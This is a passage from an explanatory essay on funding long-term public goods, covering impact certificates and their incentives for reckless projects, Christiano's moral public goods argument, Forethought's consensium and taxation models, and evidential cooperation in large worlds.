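| Expected gain or loss to the world, after costs | +$15,000 | −$60,000 |

A selfish investor prefers the reckless version. If it fails, the investor loses $10,000, just as they would if the careful version achieved nothing, and other people suffer the harm. Investors in ordinary companies have a similar incentive, but courts can at least make a company pay damages up to the value of its assets.

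One remedy is for funders to judge a project by its prospects when it began. A funder who knew the odds would pay nothing for the reckless version, even if it turned out well, so the investor would expect to lose the whole $10,000. The organisers of the 2024 round encouraged buyers to follow this principle, according to a call for proposals quoted in the wiki entry *Impact market*.

This remedy can fail because buyers must work out the original odds after a success has made the project look safer than it was, and every possible buyer must refuse. The reckless version is profitable if there is more than a one-in-three chance that somebody will pay $60,000 for a success. With five possible buyers, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of overlooking the danger, the chance that at least one pays is 41 per cent. Adding buyers makes a reward more reliable, but it also makes it more likely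 that one of them will be careless.

The organisers also screened projects before admitting them and excluded those that might do severe harm, a risk they considered especially high in AI safety. Screening works while one website controls the market, but anybody can set up another. Screening also requires judging projects in advance, which retroactive funding was meant to avoid, and it may exclude the fields that matter most to later generations.

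Manifund's fund for Manifold projects had no way to bet against a project, which Manifund thought might be one reason certificates were overpriced. Allowing such bets would counteract investors who overestimate a project's chances, but it would not solve the problem of harm. In the reckless version, a certificate is worth $30,000 on average even to somebody who knows all the odds, because its price cannot fall below zero if the project ends in disaster.

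Investors could also be required to put up a deposit that they would lose if the project did harm. In the example, a deposit of more than $40,000 would make the reckless version unprofitable. But few people would risk that much on a $10,000 project, and no deposit could cover the damage from a pandemic.

### Results that take eighty years

A reward that comes later must be larger. If the $10,000 project still has a one-in-four chance of success, an investor needs at least this much to break even:

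| Years until the reward | Investor wants 3% a year | Investor wants 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $41,200 | $42,000 |
| 10 | $53,800 | $65,200 |
| 30 | $97,100 | $172,900 |
| 80 | $426,000 | $1.98 million |

The larger sums need not cost the funder more, because $40,000 invested today at 5 per cent a year would also grow to $1.98 million in eighty years.

Few investors can wait that long, so most would buy the certificate only if they expected to resell it. At 5 per cent interest, a $10,000 certificate would sell for about $26,500 after twenty years and $70,400 after forty, if nobody learned in the meantime whether the project had worked. Every holder could be strictly selfish, like the successive owners of land behind a levee.

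Unlike land, a certificate is not useful to whoever owns it last. The last buyer must want to pay nearly $2 million for something that has already happened. People who benefit from the project will do so whether or not they pay, so they are tempted not to, like any later generation that has promised to repay an earlier one. If investors expect the last buyer to refuse, nobody will buy the certificate earlier either, just as nobody would buy government bonds they didn't expect to be repaid, and the project gets no money.

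An institution might keep its promise to pay because refusing would scare off investors in its next projects. That reason lasts only while it still wants projects whose results are further in the future. If there were a 1 per cent chance each year that it would close or change its mind, the chance of payment after eighty years would be 45 per cent, and the reward would have to rise to about $4.4 million. Optimism paused its programme within about two years of announcing its reserve. Manifund's retrospective suggests, apparently half in jest, that the final buyer will be God or a future superintelligent AI.

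Funders can shorten the wait by paying for early signs of success, such as a published discovery, but then they must again guess about distant effects. A commenter on *Invest in ACX Grants projects* raised this problem with a proposal to hand out books, arguing that buyers would know little more after a year than at the start, and that even twenty years might not reveal what the books had achieved.

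Hindsight may never help funders judge protection against catastrophe, because they, like voters, could not tell whether a programme had prevented one. They could still reward a vaccine or a detection system that the programme produced.

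## Mostly selfish owners of vast wealth: the moral public goods argument

Mostly selfish people may refuse to give anything to a cause on their own but still vote for a heavy tax to fund it. Christiano (2020), in *Moral public goods*, showed how this can happen, using an imaginary kingdom of 1,000 nobles and a million peasants.

### The kingdom

Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants, so the nobles together receive about 90 per cent of the kingdom's income. Each noble cares as much about their own welfare as about that of all the peasants combined, and not at all about the other nobles. Welfare depends on the logarithm of income, so a 1 per cent rise in income adds as much to a rich person's welfare as to a poor person's.

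Suppose 1,000 nobles each earn 10,000 coins a year and a million peasants each earn 1. Each noble values a given percentage rise in every peasant's income as much as the same rise in their own. If one noble gives the peasants a coin, the noble's income falls by a ten-thousandth and each peasant's rises by a millionth. The gift costs the noble 100 times what it is worth to them, so no noble gives. If a tax takes one coin from every noble and gives it to the peasants, each noble still loses a ten-thousandth of their income, but each peasant's income rises by a thousandth. To each noble, the tax is worth ten times what it costs them.

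| Tax on nobles | A noble's income | A peasant's income | Income a noble would find equally good if peasants still earned 1 coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 45% | 5,500 | 5.5 | 30,250 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |

Nobles like a 45 per cent tax best, because it gives the two classes equal total income. They find this tax as good as having their own income tripled. Christiano's example was a 90 per cent tax, which IssaRice identifies in *Moral public goods example* as the highest rate a noble would accept. Christiano thinks the argument supports redistributing something like 30 to 70 per cent of income, not 99 per cent.

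Nobles would want some tax even if they cared only a fifth as much about the peasants as they do, but they would give voluntarily only if they cared more than 100 times as much. Wanting a tax takes a thousandth as much concern as giving alone, because 1,000 nobles would share the cost of the tax. In a country with millions of taxpayers, the two levels of concern would differ by a factor of millions.

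Christiano calls redistribution in this kingdom a moral public good, meaning something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, whether or not they benefit personally. Long-lived public goods can be moral public goods too. Suppose 330 million Americans each value a dollar of benefit to later people as much as a hundred-millionth of a dollar for themselves, and each dollar spent on some good brings later people a dollar of benefit. Someone who gave $100 alone would value the benefit at a ten-thousandth of a cent. A tax of $100 each would raise $33 billion, and the same person would value the benefit from that at $330.

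In a real kingdom, the peasants could vote the tax through even if the nobles opposed it. People not yet born can't vote, so a tax for their benefit passes only if enough of the people paying it support it. Strictly selfish voters would lose $100. Christiano would rather exempt them, but a government can't find out who they are by asking.

### Milton Friedman's version

Forethought traces the idea to Milton Friedman's *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). Friedman wrote that the sight of poverty distressed him, but that "I am benefited equally whether I or someone else pays for its alleviation." People might therefore all be willing to contribute if everyone else did. Friedman thought public pressure could bring this about in a small community but not in a large, impersonal one. Hochman and Rodgers developed the argument in *Pareto Optimal Redistribution* (1969).

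Christiano was arguing against Friedman's son David, who had claimed that if most people want to feed the hungry, private donors will do it without a government.

### A million galaxies

Forethought applied the argument to people much richer than any noble. In its example, set after a rapid acceleration in AI, a million people each own a distant galaxy. They can fill it with simulations of themselves or with "consensium," Forethought's term for something everybody values, such as civilizations of happy people. Each owner values a galaxy of their own simulations 1,000 times as much as a galaxy of consensium, and cares almost nothing about anybody else's simulations.

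If a galaxy of their own simulations is worth 1 to an owner, the choices are worth:

| The owner's choice | If all the others choose simulations | If all the others choose consensium |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations | 1 | 1,001 |
| Consensium | 0.001 | 1,000 |

Whatever the others do, each owner does better by choosing simulations, just as each player in the ten-player game does better by keeping the dollar. But every owner is 1,000 times better off if they all choose consensium than if they all choose simulations. An agreement among a tenth of the owners would still make its members 100 times better off, and any agreement with more than 1,000 members would be worth joining if the alternative were no agreement.

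The gain is much larger than owners could usually get by trading favours. Forethought imagines two galaxy owners, one who cares about pleasure and one who cares about freedom. Each could adjust their galaxy to suit the other a little better, but even if both galaxies were nearly perfect for both owners, each would only double what they had. A hundred owners could each gain a hundredfold this way only if they found one kind of galaxy that was nearly ideal for all of them.

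### Sharing out $100 trillion

A second example includes ordinary needs. Forethought assumes that each person's satisfaction is

u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g

Here x is what the person spends on basics such as food and shelter, y is what they spend on simulations of themselves, and g is what everyone together spends on consensium. Basics matter most at first, but each extra dollar spent on them adds less than the one before.

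A person acting alone never buys consensium, because a dollar of it adds 5 × 10⁻¹² to their utility, while a dollar of simulations adds 0.025. Once they have spent x dollars on basics, another dollar of basics adds 1/(2√x), which falls to 0.025 when x reaches $400. The person therefore spends $400 on basics and the rest on simulations.

Now suppose 10 billion people agree to each spend the same amount on consensium. For each dollar a person contributes, the group spends $10 billion in total, which adds 10 billion × 5 × 10⁻¹², or 0.05, to that person's utility. That is twice what a dollar spent on simulations adds, so nobody buys simulations. An extra dollar spent on basics adds only 0.05 once a person has spent $100 on them, so everything above that goes to consensium.

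| Who owns the $100 trillion | Basics | Simulations | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | Nothing |
| 10 billion people acting alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | Nothing |
| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | Nothing | $99 trillion |

The formula gives each of the 10 billion people a score of 260 when they act alone and 505 when they act together. Someone who kept their own $10,000 while everybody else paid would score 755.

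The result depends on a threshold. Each person values simulations 5 billion times as much as consensium, so a group of 4 billion would agree to spend nothing on it. Above the threshold, how much people care hardly matters. If the 10 billion cared ten times as much about consensium, they would spend 99.99 per cent of their money on it instead of 99 per cent. If they cared a tenth as much, they would spend nothing on it.

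Forethought thinks it quite plausible that people will value private goods a few thousand or a few million times as much as shared ones, and somewhat plausible that the ratio will reach a few billion, but these are guesses about future people's preferences.

### People who give a fixed share

Forethought's examples assume that an owner values the hundredth galaxy of simulations as much as the first. Forethought argues that very rich people would soon satisfy any desire that fades as they spend more on it, so they would spend most of their money on desires that don't fade.

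If most desires do fade as people get richer, spreading wealth more widely can reduce spending on shared goods. A single king with all the nobles' income and a noble's feelings for the peasants would give away 45 per cent without any tax, because he would already have so much. A thousand nobles who couldn't agree on a tax would give nothing. Even if the owners do agree, they may spend less on shared goods than a single owner would. Suppose people want one unit of wealth for themselves and care slightly about a shared good, so they spend everything beyond that unit on it. A ruler with 100 units would spend 99 on the shared good, while ten people with ten units each would spend a total of 90.

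A more serious problem is that many people seem to give a fixed share of their income, whatever their gifts achieve. Forethought points out that people rarely start giving much more when they learn that some charities do far more good than others. Similarly, in the letters from the American civil liberties charity, offering donors a 3:1 match raised no more than offering 1:1. If all 10 billion people put 2 per cent of their money into consensium whatever it cost, they would spend $2 trillion with or without an agreement and have no reason to vote for more.

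Christiano also doubts that people weigh their own welfare against other people's as the nobles do. Someone who did but gave nothing to very effective charities would have to care about themselves more than 10 million times as much as a stranger. Someone who cared slightly more about strangers would, if they ran the world, give up their whole future to make everybody else's life slightly better. Few people fit either description. Christiano thinks people give to distant strangers for much the same reason they chip in for a local park, which is to do their part in something many people want.

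### Giving to be seen

Some critics of Christiano's argument think people give to charity mostly to look generous, to others or to themselves. They point out that people who wanted to end poverty would press for a treaty to share the cost, as governments did to protect the ozone layer. People who give to look generous have less use for a treaty, because a compulsory payment wouldn't show generosity.

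Christiano replied that rich countries do share a target of spending 0.7 per cent of national income on aid, and that most treaties are weak anyway. Actual spending has not followed the target. The moral public goods argument also implies that voters in large countries should be more willing to support aid, since each voter's tax dollar brings many more from other taxpayers. But around 2020, the countries that gave the largest share of their income included Norway, Luxembourg and Sweden, which are all small.

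The comparison is not decisive, since these countries are also unusually rich and their voters may be more generous for other reasons. In the experiment with books for children after a fire, people gave mainly for the child's sake, but a wish to look generous could matter more when the beneficiaries are unborn.

### Bad goals and threats

An agreement is possible only if people want some of the same things. If they want entirely the same things, they don't need one.

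The shared goal may also be worthless or harmful. Forethought's examples are punishing wrongdoers excessively and leaving huge regions of space as nature reserves. It doesn't expect harmful goals to outweigh good ones, because most people's values are not directly opposed.

A group may also settle on a narrower goal than it could have. Suppose 1 billion of the 10 billion people are nationalists who value a dollar spent on their nation at 1 cent and a dollar spent on consensium at 0.01 cents. If the nationalists cooperate with one another to fund their nation, each member gets $10 million of value for every dollar they contribute. If they cooperate with everybody on consensium, each gets only $1 million. They would therefore fund the nation, and future people elsewhere would get nothing.

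Pooling money for a shared goal also lets other people threaten the whole group at once with an outcome that all its members dread. Forethought thinks the members would still gain overall, but people who care most about avoiding terrible outcomes would bear more of the risk and get less of the benefit.

### Why Forethought relies on taxes

Social pressure can make people contribute, but Forethought doubts that it works in communities of more than a few thousand people. In Forethought's model of assurance contracts, these voluntary agreements usually fail unless the gains from cooperating are enormous. Charging for access doesn't work, because people who don't pay can still be glad that a distant civilization is flourishing.

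Forethought therefore concludes that governments should tax people and spend the money on goods that the people vote for. A voter chooses between everybody paying and nobody paying, so even a small concern for others can lead them to vote yes. The median vote in the Intergenerational Goods Game worked in a similar way. Power should be widely shared, because a ruler who owns everything would have to pay for these goods alone.

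However, a tax might not fund consensium if people are divided among too many governments. If the 10 billion people lived in ten countries of equal size, a tax of one dollar per person would raise only a billion dollars in each country, worth 0.005 to each taxpayer. Each would get 0.025 from spending the dollar on simulations instead, so all ten countries would vote to spend nothing on consensium. A treaty could solve this, but the countries would then have to stop one another from free-riding.

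Taxation is also less vulnerable than an assurance contract to people who might edit their own minds to avoid being asked to pay. Under the contract, one person who did this would score 755 instead of 505 by their original values, but if everybody did it, they would all be back at 260. A tax takes the same amount from people whether they care or not, so editing their minds would save them nothing unless their vote decided the result.

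A tax makes people pay even if they don't care about the good, and goals shared only by a minority may go unfunded. Forethought would prefer a system that let any group fund what its members value without charging anyone else, but has not found one.

### Would ordinary democracies be enough?

Goldstein and Salib argue in *Liberalism Forever* (2026) that markets and democratic government can manage the far future without radically new institutions. They think Forethought focuses too much on what voters want and neglects what leaders need to do to stay in power.

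Suppose a leader has $1 billion to spend. An autocrat who depends on 1,000 supporters can pay each of them $1 million. A president who depends on 50 million voters can give them only $20 each, so a public good that costs $1 billion and is worth $30 to each voter is a better way to win their support. Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason why this should change in the far future.

The argument works well for public goods that voters enjoy themselves. But if 60 per cent of the benefit goes to later people, the good is worth only $12 to each voter, and the president does better by handing out the $20. Voters would have to value the later benefits at $8 or more to change this, so the president's incentives still depend on how much voters care about the future.

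Goldstein and Salib also suggest that people may live much longer. Someone who expects to live for thousands of years has selfish reasons to want a good distant future. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that such a person would mostly prefer private investments, whose returns they could keep, but might also fund research, because they would eventually benefit from the growth it brings. The research would then benefit people born later too, even though no one intended that.

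They also expect AI to make bargaining easier, which would help people settle disputes over costs and benefits among themselves. Forethought expects AI to remove some of the same obstacles but is less hopeful about public goods, because easier bargaining does not stop people from free-riding.

Goldstein and Salib worry more about elections. If anybody could create AI voters who shared their opinions, whoever could afford the most computing power could buy the result, and leaders would no longer have to please a broad public. Possible remedies include limiting AI's total share of the vote and denying votes to AIs that merely act for a particular person. A mostly selfish public would need some such limit in order to fund public goods by voting for taxes.

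### Choices as evidence

Another proposal needs no government. Suppose two identical computer programs must each choose whether to share some money or grab it, and neither can affect the other. Each does better by grabbing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both share than if both grab. Since they are identical, they will make the same choice. Evidential decision theory judges an action by what it would be evidence of. It recommends sharing, because if one program shares, that is evidence that the other will too. Causal decision theory recommends grabbing, because it considers only what an action causes.

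*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld 2017) applied this reasoning to the universe as a whole. If the universe is large enough, it contains many beings who reason much as humans do but are too far away for them and us ever to affect each other. Oesterheld's idea is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

Forethought argues that ECL is especially well suited to shared goods. If someone spends a dollar on simulations of themselves, this is evidence that similar beings elsewhere are spending money on simulations of *themselves*, which is worth nothing to the first person. If they spend it on consensium, it is evidence that the others are buying consensium too, which they do value. The number of dollars of consensium that go with each dollar of their own is roughly:

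similar beings who share their public values ÷ similar beings who share their private values

In the $100 trillion example, a person would choose consensium if this ratio were above 5 billion. The beings need not be identical to the person. If each being's choice were only 1 per cent correlated with the person's, and the denominator counted only the person, 500 billion beings would be enough. Forethought suggests the true ratio could be more than 10³⁰.

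Free-riding disappears because people who decide to keep their money must expect the others to keep theirs too, so they can no longer hope to score 755 by being the only one to do so. A ruler who owned everything on Earth would have the same reason to spend on consensium as anyone else.

A strictly selfish person has no such reason. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a set of answers to common objections, points out that nobody can give ice cream to someone in a distant part of the universe who wants to eat it. Beings so far apart can only give one another a universe that contains more of what they care about.

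### What evidential cooperation takes for granted

Philosophers disagree about evidential decision theory. Suppose a medical condition causes both a desire to smoke and cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Evidential decision theory seems to imply that people should avoid smoking because it is a sign of cancer, even though avoiding it would not protect them. Its defenders reply that people who notice their desire to smoke already have the evidence, so deciding to smoke adds nothing. A similar argument could count against ECL, since people who have already noticed their generous inclinations may learn little more about other beings by giving.

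Supporters also argue that people who are unsure should act as if evidential decision theory were true, because far more is at stake if it is. If a person thought the theory had a 1 per cent chance of being right, and it implied that a dollar of consensium was worth 1,000 times as much as a dollar of simulations, they could expect to gain ten times what they gave up. But by the same argument, a tiny chance of an enormous reward could justify almost anything. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* accepts this objection for anybody who is nearly certain of causal decision theory, but argues that nobody should be that certain.

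Uncertainty about what other beings want also reduces the gain from cooperation. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, considered two types of being with different goals, each able to spend money on either goal. If the value of spending on a goal rises with the square root of the amount spent, and each being thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that any other has the opposite goal, cooperation makes them about 41 per cent better off. The gain falls to about 5 per cent if they think the chance is 25 per cent, and to less than 1 per cent if they think it is 10 per cent. A goal that both types share avoids this loss. Treutlein also found that a compromise among everybody can break down because some members would do better in a smaller group, as the nationalists would.

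Beings in very different circumstances may not agree about what counts as cooperating. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* suggests that they could all make the same general commitment to help others who cooperate, whatever that involves where they live. It also mentions unpublished work according to which this problem is serious enough to make ECL irrelevant.

Another objection is that the beings whose choices resemble a person's may mostly share that person's values. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, finds this plausible. If so, many of these beings would share the person's private goals as well as the public ones, so the ratio could be far too low. The three people who wrote Forethought's paper disagree about how closely values correlate with ways of deciding.

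This objection is stronger for some private goals than for others. A person who wants to spread a particular culture may have many counterparts elsewhere who want to spread the same one, so buying consensium would be evidence that those counterparts had also given up that goal. But if a person wants only their own comfort, none of their counterparts, however similar, want that person to be comfortable. The ratio can therefore be higher for selfish people than for idealists.

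*Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* adds that if similar beings don't share a person's values, their values are probably too hard to predict for any trade to work. They might have no interest in civilizations of happy people. In that case, a person who bought consensium would have no reason to think anyone else was buying it.
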